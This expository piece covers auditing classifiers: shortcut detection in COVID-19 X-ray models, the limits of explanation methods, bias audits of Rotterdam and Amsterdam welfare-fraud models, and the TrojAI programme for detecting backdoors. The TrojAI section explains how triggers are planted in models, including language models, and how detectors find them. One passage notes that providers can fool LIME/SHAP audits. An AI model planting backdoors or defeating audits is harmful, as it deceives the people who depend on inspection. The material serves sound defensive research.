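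A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, looked for shortcuts in the datasets themselves. Its "detectives" are networks that each respond to one cue, such as the sharpness of an image. If a detective can separate a dataset's COVID-19 images from the rest, a classifier could use that cue too. The study found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

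### SHAP and LIME

SHAP and LIME are two popular methods that need only black-box access, so an outside auditor can use them as well. To see how they work, take an invented classifier whose score depends on whether the X-ray has a hospital marker and whether the lungs are cloudy:

| | Clear lungs | Cloudy lungs |
|---|---|---|
| No marker | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Marker | 0.5 | 0.9 |

An image with both features scores 0.9. How much of that is due to the marker?

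SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes:

- If the marker comes first, it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.5, which is 0.4. The cloudiness then adds another 0.4.
- If the cloudiness comes first, it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.3, which is 0.2. The marker then adds 0.6.

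The marker's average is 0.5 and the cloudiness's is 0.3. Together they make up the whole difference between 0.9 and 0.1.

Ten features already have 3.6 million possible orders, so in practice SHAP uses a sample of them. The user also has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent. For tables of data, SHAP usually fills in values from other cases. For images, it can block out groups of pixels.

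LIME makes altered copies of the input and records the classifier's score for each. It then fits a weighted sum of the features to these scores, giving more influence to copies that resemble the original, and presents the features' weights as the explanation. If all four versions in the table count equally, LIME agrees with SHAP: 0.5 for the marker and 0.3 for the cloudiness. If LIME ignores the version with neither feature because it resembles the original least, the weights become 0.6 and 0.4. Both results summarize the table correctly, but neither shows that the marker matters more when the lungs are cloudy.

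### Testing the explanations

A saliency map can look convincing but have little to do with the classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers and, separately, trained networks on random labels. A map that explains the network should change drastically in both cases, but some methods produced much the same map. Only two of the methods fully passed, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). Many methods still produced a sensible-looking map for a handwritten zero when the network had been trained on random labels and could only guess. The 2018 paper compares this to edge detection, which finds the outlines in a picture without any trained model.

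Other researchers have argued that the result depends on the choice of images. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a modified check that uses images with several objects. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, failed the original checks but passes this one.

A method that passes such a check may still not help people find shortcuts. In a well-known demonstration, researchers used LIME to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them, but snow is easy to spot. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for.

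Researchers trained classifiers on images in which they had planted shortcuts. For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children before puberty and trained a network to estimate bone age. They counted a classifier as relying on the tag if adding the tag to other images made it put more than 85% of them in the pre-puberty class. They also used a striped pattern and a blurred background as shortcuts, and trained classifiers on knee X-rays and dog breeds.

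The researchers scored the similarity of saliency maps from 0 to 1. In the bone-age task, four methods were compared with an ideal map that highlights only the tag:

| Classifier and image | Similarity to the ideal map |
|---|---|
| Relies on the tag, image has the tag | 0.65 to 0.81 |
| Does not rely on the tag, image has the tag | 0.46 to 0.61 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the classifier relied on it, but they also tended to highlight it when the classifier didn't. Even users who knew about the blur had trouble detecting it with any of the methods.

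For images without the tag, the researchers compared the two classifiers' maps. Guided backpropagation scored 0.75 for similarity, so its maps hardly revealed the fault. The other three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which counts as weak similarity on the paper's scale, so their maps did differ. But this difference is little help to someone who has only the faulty classifier, because they can't make the comparison.

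The study then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The answers ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median answers for classifiers with a shortcut:

| What people saw | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
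| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more doubtful, but a rating of 3 still falls short of rejection. Only people who both knew about the possible shortcuts and saw concept scores rejected the faulty classifier. Concept scores measure how much a classifier depends on a feature that the user names in advance, so they help only users who already suspect a particular feature.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It also points out that researchers have no agreed way to compare explanation methods.

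### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some of the trouble is unavoidable. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the score minus the baseline score, as 0.5 and 0.3 did above. It is linear if, whenever the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's contribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, and the paper's definition also covers the averaged version that DeGrave and colleagues used.

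An example with a single feature, x, shows the problem. The baseline is x = 0 and the case to explain is x = 1. Classifier A's score is x. Classifier B's score climbs from 0 to 2 at x = 0.5 and then falls, passing 1 at x = 1. Both scores go from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the case, so any complete method must give x a contribution of 1 in both. But a small increase in x from 1 raises A's score and lowers B's. A rejected loan applicant could not tell from the contribution whether to raise x or lower it.

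The theorem extends this to any number of features. For any two ways a classifier might respond to a feature near a given input, there are models that respond in those two ways and have exactly the same contribution for that feature. So if a user decides between the two from the contributions alone, then in the worst case

sensitivity ≤ 1 − specificity

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and 1 − specificity is the chance of a false alarm when it is absent. If the two are equal, the test does no better than a coin flip.

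This is a worst-case result, and it requires a family of models flexible enough to include classifiers like B. All the common methods work for a purely linear classifier. Real networks might also behave more simply than the theorem allows, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested how well each method could tell whether raising a feature would raise the score, and whether the score responded to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image test was rather hard because it treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas an auditor would usually ask about a whole marker.

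Grouping features may help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that contributions of single features can fail even for very simple functions if the features are correlated, but it also proves a positive result for groups. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. If two features carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on the first, and the next run an equally good model that relies mostly on the second. A faithful ranking then has to change the order of the two features from one model to the other.

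Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the cruder approach of changing a feature and seeing how the score responds. Suppose a score can't change faster than the features do, and the auditor wants to know whether a 5% change in a pixel can move the score by more than 1%. By their formula, five random queries will detect this with a probability of 92%, without false alarms. For ten pixels that may act together, getting above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so nobody can test a whole X-ray this way. The COVID-19 team avoided this problem by using saliency maps to choose what to test, and their marker swap tested one cue directly.

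### Looking at the layers inside

All these methods relate the input to the output. With white-box access, researchers can also study activations, the numbers that a network's inner layers compute for each image.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a layer's activations to detect something specific, such as a hospital marker. If it succeeds, the information is present in that layer, but the network may not be using it. Researchers can use a concept direction to test whether the marker affects the score for a disease. They collect images with and without the marker, find the direction in which their activations differ, and check whether a small step in that direction raises the score. The concept scores in the 2022 user study work this way.

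Both methods require someone to think of the marker first, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that rebuilds the activations from a long list of features, only a few of which can be active for any one image. People or a language model then name a feature by looking at the images that activate it. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* that ten such features were enough to recover up to 87.8% of a medical image model's performance on further tasks. They aimed to make the model's features readable, not to find faults.

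Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used a sparse autoencoder to automatically identify shortcuts, or misleading cues, in chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. They then penalised the classifier during training whenever its score responded to those cues. Accuracy reached its ceiling even for the group of images on which the classifier did worst. But the researchers had built the shortcut into the data, so we can't tell from this experiment how often the method would find one that nobody knew about. They also found that training against a probe can shift the information to where that probe no longer detects it. In most of their settings a newly fitted probe could find it again, so an auditor should fit a new probe to each new version of a model.

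In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) make the boldest claim, that inspecting a network's mechanism "finds what behavioural testing cannot." A vision transformer divides an image into patches, and its attention heads determine how much information each patch passes on. Muhumuza and Kalenzi examined all 144 heads of one such network. On one X-ray, one head put 35% of its weight on a corner patch with printed text, whereas an even split would give each of the 196 patches about 0.5%. The head favoured the corner over the lungs in 123 of 200 X-rays. After the researchers painted over the text with artificial tissue, the weight on the lungs in those 123 images rose by about half.

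Muhumuza and Kalenzi then switched off the head in a classifier trained to diagnose chest X-rays. The label changed in 4.9% of the images where the head had favoured the corner, and in 5.2% of the others. When they switched off two more suspicious heads, the figures were 9.8% and 11.7%. They conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information, so the shortcut survives and tests of the output can't detect it. But these numbers are also what one would expect if the diagnosis doesn't depend on the text. The head already existed in a network trained on everyday photographs, so it can't have begun as a link between hospital text and disease. A more direct test is to erase the text and see whether the diagnosis changes.

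None of these three 2026 studies shows a previously unknown fault that changed a classifier's diagnoses. The COVID-19 audit is better evidence that inspection can find what ordinary testing misses. The classifier had an AUC of 0.99 on the standard test, and even the test on the other dataset could not have shown that it relied on the markers or the shoulders.

### Leads or assurance

DeGrave and colleagues think hospitals should require explanations before using a medical classifier. Adebayo, Bilodeau and their co-authors give good reasons not to accept an explanation as proof that a classifier is sound. A saliency map that highlights only the lungs is weak evidence, because the maps can miss a blurred background entirely and can look sensible for a network that only guesses. A provider can also deliberately make explanations misleading, for example by building a classifier that gives harmless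 answers on the altered copies of an input that LIME and SHAP use.

The two views are compatible if explanations are used to decide what to test. If an explanation highlights a side marker, an auditor can specify that swapping the marker must not change the label, then test this on a few thousand randomly chosen X-rays. If no labels change, the rule of three gives an upper limit on how often the specification fails. This gives real assurance, but only about side markers. Someone still has to think of other cues to test, and a person who plants a cue deliberately will choose one that auditors are unlikely to look for.

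Better data would remove many shortcuts before anyone has to find them. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that every hospital in a study should contribute both positive and negative cases, so that recognising the hospital doesn't reveal the diagnosis. In their experiments, changing the data had a large effect, much larger than that of changing the network's design, which made little difference.

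## Inspecting Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model from the inside

The COVID-19 team had to rebuild the classifiers it examined because few developers had released their trained models. In Rotterdam, journalists obtained the actual classifier that the city had used to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud, along with its code and training data.

Rotterdam has about 30,000 welfare recipients. From 2017 to 2021, the city gave each of them a risk score between 0 and 1, using a model it had built with the consulting firm Accenture. Officials ranked everyone by score and referred the top tenth for investigation. They typically investigated 1,000 to 1,500 people a year. Some people only had to show documents such as bank statements, while others received home visits from investigators who reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Even small errors could lead to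 benefit cuts and large repayment demands.

Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, a team led by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describe the system in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. It had 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' opinions, some of them about a person's appearance. It was trained on data about people the city had already investigated, each labelled "fraud" or "no fraud", with honest mistakes counted as fraud.

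### Gradient boosting with two trees

The model is a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this person under 30?", in which each answer leads to another question or to a number. Training builds the trees one after another and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier trees.

Take an invented city whose past investigations cover four groups of equal size:

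| Group | Share with fraud | Score after tree 1 | Remaining error | Score after tree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30, missed an appointment | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.2 | 0.8 |
| Under 30, missed none | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 30 or over, missed an appointment | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 30 or over, missed none | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

The first tree splits people once, by age, and predicts the average for each age group. This average is too low for young people who missed an appointment and too high for other young people. The second tree splits people by age and by whether they missed an appointment. It adds 0.2 for young people who missed one, subtracts 0.2 for other young people, and makes no change for everyone else.

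In practice each tree usually makes only part of the correction, so a model needs many more trees. Rotterdam's model had 500, with up to nine questions each. Anyone with the model file can read all the questions, but that doesn't reveal much, because the effect of one input depends on the others. In the invented city, a missed appointment raises a young person's score by 0.4 but doesn't change an older person's. To find out what an input does, the journalists had to run the model on many different people.

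### How the journalists got the model

Lighthouse Reports sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries over two years, according to its *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Authorities typically answered that disclosure would make fraud easier or expose proprietary technology. Of the dozens of cities the journalists contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code.

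Rotterdam first released the code that trained the model, a list of its inputs and the importance of each, the city's own performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. It handed over the model file later, when it faced possible court action.

Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy. Instead it sent a web page of histograms, charts that show how many people have each value of an input. When the journalists looked at the page's source code, they found the actual records behind the charts. The records contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes, but they were still real people's welfare files. The city said "this should not have happened", reported the leak to its privacy officer and asked the journalists to delete the data. After consulting lawyers and privacy experts, they decided to keep it for the analysis and delete it after publication.

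This unusually thorough public inspection of a welfare model relied partly on a privacy breach. Lighthouse Reports also made a synthetic dataset of artificial people, with roughly the same statistical patterns as the real ones, that others can use to repeat the tests. A city could release data like this on purpose, but it would not be a perfect substitute for the real data, since one of the results on gender was reversed in the synthetic version.

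American agencies tend to disclose less. Feathers, a reporter at The Markup, recounts in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that some agencies gave a privacy group their contracts for a fraud-detection system. The contracts provided for validation tests, but when the group asked for the results, the agencies resisted or called them proprietary.

Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that a critical reading of the system's input list and the history of Dutch welfare policy could have revealed the biases before the system went into use. An input such as enrolment in a language course should have raised questions. But without the model file, the list can't show how strong an input's effect is, or even its direction. For instance, it can't show that the model flagged Turkish speakers less often than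 average, or that being single made little difference to the score while the length of someone's current or last relationship did matter.

### Two tests for unequal treatment

The first test was statistical parity, which requires the model to flag the same share of each group:

P(d = 1 | G = 1) = P(d = 1 | G = 0)

Here d = 1 means a person's score is in the top tenth, and G is the person's group, for example 1 for women and 0 for men. To check this, the journalists ran the model on the training data and compared the results for real women and men.

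A difference between the groups need not come from gender itself. If the women in the data are younger, their age could explain their higher scores. The second test, controlled statistical parity, therefore holds all other characteristics, C, at the same values c:

P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c)

With 315 inputs, it is hard to find a man and a woman who match on everything but gender. So the journalists made two copies of the dataset, changed everyone in one to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and scored both. Any difference between a person's two scores could only come from gender.

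| Comparison | Real groups | One attribute changed |
|---|---|---|
| Women against men | 0.01 higher average score | Almost 0.02 higher |
| People who have not passed the Dutch language requirement against those who have | Almost 2 times as likely to get a flag | More than 1.5 times |
| Parents against the average | Almost 1.7 times as many flags | 1.09 times, with one child |

For parents, the two tests give very different results. Having a child raises the score slightly, but most of the gap between parents and other people comes from other things parents have in common, such as having been in a relationship. Being a woman also raises the score, but other differences between men and women partly offset this effect. In the synthetic data they offset it completely, and the model flagged men slightly more often than women.

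Enough people score close to the threshold that even differences of 0.01 or 0.02 matter. The model flagged women about 1.25 times as often as men.

Language had a larger effect. About 20 inputs concerned language. When the journalists changed the proficiency inputs all at once, the model flagged 2.2 times as many people with poor Dutch as with good Dutch. The Netherlands Institute of Human Rights considers selection by language indirect discrimination by origin. Rotterdam eventually agreed that these inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for a migrant background, though it pointed out that some people born in the Netherlands also read and write poorly.

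Individually modest effects can add up. When the journalists gave everyone in the data the characteristics of a migrant mother, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when they gave everyone those of a single Dutch man.

### People who could not exist

Changing one input alone can produce a person who could not exist. Rotterdam's data had one input for whether someone is a parent and another for the number of children, so changing only the first could produce a parent with no children. The journalists studied the code and the data, found more than 130 such dependencies, and changed the linked inputs together. For example, nine yes-or-no inputs recorded a person's district, and only one of them could be "yes".

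Other combinations are possible but very unlikely, such as a person over 60 with a small child. The model may have seen no similar case in training, so its score for one is weak evidence of how it scores real people. LIME and SHAP have the same weakness, because the altered copies they make of an input can also contain unlikely combinations.

Changing one input while holding the others fixed can also understate its effect. Several inputs about contacts with the city partly reflected whether someone had passed the language requirement. A test that changes only the official language result leaves those inputs unchanged, although for a real person they would tend to change too.

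One could try to work out which characteristics cause which others, and change them accordingly. *Study on fair algorithms for policy-making*, from the Dutch statistics office CBS, describes a fairness method that combines the attribute-change principle with estimates of causes. But the result depends on those estimates, and people can reasonably disagree about how someone's life would differ if they had been born a man.

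### Weak predictions and an unused test

The city evaluated the model and found it only 50% better than random selection at predicting fraud. In a random sample of recipients, about 21% had broken a rule, deliberately or not. If the improvement held for the whole population, about 32 of every 100 people the model flagged would have broken a rule, and the city would have investigated 68 who had not. AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who reviewed the performance data for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing". Her description is slightly harsh if the city's figure is right, but a 50% improvement is a poor result for a system with 315 inputs about people's private lives.

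The code also contained a script that checks whether people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status are too common in the top tenth. This is nearly the same as the journalists' first test. The handbook for data scientists doesn't mention the script, and Rotterdam confirmed that the city had not used it. But the city said it suspended the model in 2021 because similar internal assessments had found bias it couldn't remove, even after changing the selection of inputs four times. The city seems to have tested for bias in some other way, but the released material doesn't show how or when.

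### What the files could not show

The journalists had the code, the model and the training inputs, but they could not tell whether the model made more mistakes about women than about men. They needed the outcome of each case for that, but the city withheld the "fraud" and "no fraud" labels on privacy grounds, and the leaked records did not include them. If young people do break the rules more often, even an accurate model will flag them more often and so fail statistical parity.

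The labels would have helped, but the city knew the outcome only for people it had investigated. It had often chosen them because of an anonymous tip or a campaign aimed at one group, such as young men in a particular neighbourhood. Suppose tips uncover fraud more often than campaigns do, and more of the women in the data came from tips. The model would then associate women with fraud even if men and women cheated equally often. Only outcomes from a random sample could show whether this had happened, and the journalists did not know which records came from one.

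The training data was also unrepresentative of the city. About half of the people in it had the label "fraud", compared with 21% in the random sample. Only 52 were under 27, whereas a representative dataset of that size would have had about 880. Age was nevertheless the most important input by far, with almost three times the weight of the next one, and the model was hardest on young people.

This affects the journalists' results too, because they took their threshold from the training data, where scores tend to be higher than in the real population. In the copy in which everyone was a migrant mother, 26% of people scored above that threshold. With an estimate of the real threshold, the figure was nearly 50%. Lighthouse Reports expects the direction of the differences to hold for the whole city, which seems likely, but the exact ratios may not. The results also describe only the 2020–2021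 model. Rotterdam retrained it every year, and about 70% of the inputs were the same as in the first version.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set out to avoid these faults. When the newsroom asked for documents in early 2023, the city supplied them immediately. Guo and Geiger (2025) describe the attempt in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, which the Pulitzer Center also published.

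Smart Check screened new welfare applications and sent those that scored above 0.56 to an investigator. It used only 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets and the number of addresses on file, and the city left out gender, nationality and age. The model was an explainable boosting machine, a form of boosting in which each tree uses one input, or sometimes two. The score is therefore a sum of separate contributions, and people can plot each one as a curve to see what it does.

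Smart Check would pass Rotterdam's second test perfectly. Gender and nationality are not inputs, so changing them can't change the score. But other inputs can go along with nationality, and the first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants very differently, as these figures from Lighthouse Reports show:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants that the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
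| Share of flags that are wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants that it flags wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate that it flags | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on every measure except the second, on which Dutch applicants fared worse. The city chose to equalise the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

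No adjustment can equalise every measure here. The figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. Suppose the city had reached its goal exactly, with 15% of each group flagged wrongly. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, the chance of being flagged would then be 28% (15/53) for Dutch applicants and 37% (15/40) for non-Dutch applicants. The city couldn't equalise those chances without giving up its chosen measure, unless its model never flagged anyone wrongly.

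The city then tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts checked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people of non-Western nationality almost twice as often as Westerners. Caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city retrained it, giving more weight to past cases of Westerners who needed investigation and non-Westerners who did not, and less weight to the opposite cases. This almost closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. It also widened the gap between parents and non-parents, which the city had not checked.

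In mid-2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers did and was hardly better at finding the applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. In November the city cancelled the project, after spending roughly €500,000 on it and another €35,000 on a review by the consultancy Deloitte.

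The model probably flagged too many people because its threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the threshold would have been easy. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and part of it could be chance. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about 15% of all applicants, a gap of 22% between men and women would appear about one time in ten even if the model treated both alike. The team wanted another year of testing, which might have settled this, but the tests would have involved real applicants.

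Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* quotes the researcher Hilde Weerts as saying that "you can only really determine discrimination once it has already occurred." Amsterdam's experience supports her. The city tested its model on recent applications and nearly closed the gap by correcting it, but the correction didn't hold for the next group of applicants.

Some critics objected to the project regardless of the test results. A council of welfare recipients and advocates called it disproportionate because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that cancelling it meant going back to caseworkers whose decisions the city had also found to be biased.

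Amsterdam handled the privacy problem better than Rotterdam. The journalists designed the tests, and the city ran them on its own computers and returned only totals, broken down by characteristics such as gender, age, citizenship and parenthood. These totals included real outcomes, which Rotterdam had never provided. The arrangement requires trust because a city could return invented numbers, a problem that cryptographic audits try to solve. The journalists saw no sign that Amsterdam had invented any, but the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, and some of the new figures differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain.

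### Disclosure elsewhere in Europe

Sweden's social insurance agency gave journalists far less, rejecting nearly all of the dozens of requests that Lighthouse Reports (2024) sent it over three years. The journalists eventually obtained an unpublished dataset on thousands of applicants for a child-support benefit. The agency stopped using the model after they reported discrimination and the data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*. IMY has since closed the case.

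IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that Britain's welfare department is testing a model that selects Universal Credit claims for review. The department says that staff will make all the decisions. Staff also made all the decisions in Rotterdam and Amsterdam, where the harm began with the investigation.

In France, the dispute is about which version of the model the public may see. The family benefits fund, CNAF, gives recipients a monthly risk score and uses it to choose whom to check. CNAF confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its earlier model for bias. Fifteen organisations challenged that model before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and ten more joined them in January 2026, according to EDRi's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026).

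That same month, CNAF switched to a new model and published it, but the claimants are contesting a decision made while the old one was in use. One of them, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2026), formally requested the old model on 28 January and had received no reply by its next court filing.

Cnaf told its ethics committee in October 2025 that it had excluded sensitive inputs such as gender and nationality from both models, which supports its claim that it does not discriminate directly. Amsterdam had excluded them too, so excluding them doesn't rule out indirect discrimination. The claimants want the court to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose ruling would apply across the EU. They expected a hearing in spring 2026, but there appears to be no judgment yet.

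## Searching finished models for hidden behaviour in the TrojAI programme

Someone can deliberately hide behaviour in a classifier, unlike the unfairness the journalists were looking for in Rotterdam, which nobody had put into the model on purpose. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to recognise traffic signs. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data and labels them "speed limit sign". The trained classifier recognises ordinary stop signs correctly, but anyone can make the car drive through one by putting a yellow sticky note on it.

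Researchers call the yellow square a trigger and the hidden behaviour a backdoor or trojan. Ordinary testing is very unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because even a large random sample of road photographs won't include a trigger that appears only when an attacker wants it to. People who download or buy a model usually can't check its training data for yellow squares either.

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, set up the TrojAI programme to find out whether inspectors can detect backdoors from the finished model alone. Its first competitive round began in 2020, and its final report came out in January 2026.

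### How NIST built the tests

NIST and its partners trained models and planted backdoors in about half of them. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, count 19,264 models. Some are malware detectors with a few small layers, and the largest are language models with up to 9 billion learned numbers. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists 27 rounds between June 2020 and December 2024, after an initial "round 0".

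The early rounds used invented traffic signs pasted onto road scenes, as in NIST's *Round 2 Holdout Dataset*. To plant a backdoor, the testers added a coloured polygon to some training images and changed those images' labels. Many triggers worked only under certain conditions, such as when the polygon was red, in a particular position or on one type of sign. Other triggers were filters that gave the whole picture a sepia tone, which were harder to find for detectors that searched for a small patch.

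For the first round, NIST published 1,000 models and said which ones had backdoors, so that teams could develop their detectors. It kept another 100 for testing and a further 100 in reserve. Teams submitted their detectors as packaged programs, which ran on NIST's computers without an internet connection. A detector received a model with all its weights, could use some clean example inputs, and returned a probability that the model had a backdoor. Teams could submit about every 12 hours, so they might gradually adapt their detectors to the test models, and the reserve set showed whether they had done so.

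### Scoring the detectors

NIST first scored detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector gives the correct answer probability q, its penalty for that model is −ln q, and its score is the average penalty. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.693. The pass mark was half of that, 0.3465, which a detector would reach by always giving the correct answer a probability of 0.71.

Four teams passed on the first round's test models. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reports that the best entries of two of them, IceTorch and Perspecta, passed again on the reserve set, with scores of 0.22 and 0.28. The other two teams failed with 0.40 and 0.41, but the margin of error was about 0.12, so they may just have been unlucky. IceTorch also had an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

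Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily. A detector that is 99% sure and wrong gets a penalty of 4.6. In the second round, one detector from Indiana University had an AUC of 0.71, so it had some ability to tell trojaned models from clean ones, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, about nine times the score for always answering 0.5. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without making their detectors better at separating the two kinds of model. The programme eventually made AUC its main measure.

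### Looking for traces in the weights

One family of detectors looks for traces that a backdoor can leave in a model's weights, without running the model. Suppose a trigger makes the model classify every sign as a speed limit sign. In the last layer of the network, each class has a row of weights that determine how much each feature counts towards it. The row for "speed limit" has to produce a high score for almost any sign that carries the trigger, so large positive weights accumulate in it. If the weights in each of nine rows add up to about 2 and those in the tenth add up to 5, an inspector would suspect that the tenth class is the target of a backdoor.

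Many backdoors are less obvious, so teams computed many statistics for each model, such as the average and most extreme weights in every layer. They then trained a second classifier, often a gradient boosting machine like Rotterdam's, to tell clean models from backdoored ones. This method is fast. One detector took about ten minutes for a whole round of malware models.

Comparing weights directly is difficult because equivalent networks can have their weights in a different order. In the small network from the section on aircraft, y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x), swapping the two terms changes the order of the weights but not the output. Similarly, two networks trained from different random starting weights can store equivalent features in different places, so the fifth weight of one may not correspond to the fifth weight of the other.

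Sorting each layer's weights by size solves this problem. It raised the AUC of a simple detector from 0.54 to 0.87 on a set of networks that recognise handwritten digits. But many models in the later rounds began as copies of the same published network, so their weights still corresponded by position. Sorting discarded that information, and the AUC fell from 1.0 to 0.80 for one type of image network.

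### Reconstructing the trigger

The other family works backwards from the behaviour to the trigger. For the traffic signs, the inspector starts with clean images of stop signs and adds the same patch to all of them. The gradient shows how to change each pixel of the patch to raise the "speed limit" score. The program makes a small change in that direction, shrinks the patch where it can, and repeats hundreds of times. It then does the same for the other classes. In a clean model, it should take a large patch to get most stop signs classified as something else. If a tiny patch is enough for one class, the model probably has a backdoor.

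Searching every combination of classes takes a long time. A team from Purdue University therefore wrote a program that works on one class at a time and runs longer on those whose patches are shrinking fastest. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99%. Speed matters most for models that find several objects in one picture, because existing scanners took an average of 50 hours for each model and the competition allowed ten minutes. Another Purdue program took a few hundred seconds.

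Text needs a different approach from images because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. The Purdue team replaced the unknown trigger word with a mixture of every word in the vocabulary, used gradients to adjust the proportions, and looked for words whose share grew.

Many of the false alarms come from shortcuts that clean models have learned by accident. A classifier may have learned that cows stand on grass, so adding a patch of grass can make it label other animals as cows. The side markers on the COVID-19 X-rays were the same kind of shortcut. To filter out such cases, another Purdue program checks whether the patch merely reproduces the ordinary difference between two classes. If two people differ only in their noses, a patch that adds one person's nose to the other's face is not evidence of tampering.

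The testers also tried to reduce this problem by training their models to resist small manipulations of the input. Kulp-McDowall wrote in the announcement of the third round that they had varied this training to see how it affected detection. But whether a weakness is deliberate may not matter much to a buyer, since an attacker can also exploit a natural trigger.

### Detection results

These are the best AUCs Reese and colleagues report for the two approaches in some rounds. Dashes mark rounds without a comparable figure.

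| Round | What the models do | Weight analysis | Trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Recognise traffic signs | – | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | Judge whether a text is positive or negative | – | 0.95 |
| August 2022 | Find objects in images | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Recognise traffic signs | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| February 2023 | Find objects in images | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| November 2023 | Detect Android malware | 0.99 | 0.99 |
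| February 2024 | Detect hostile network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Generate text | – | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models is less impressive than it looks, partly because the round had only 12 test models. If six of them had backdoors, even a detector that caught all six could miss up to 39% of such models, at 95% confidence. The backdoors were also easy to find, because the models had practically memorised their triggers. For example, a model whose trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer" would supply the last two words when given "mercury".

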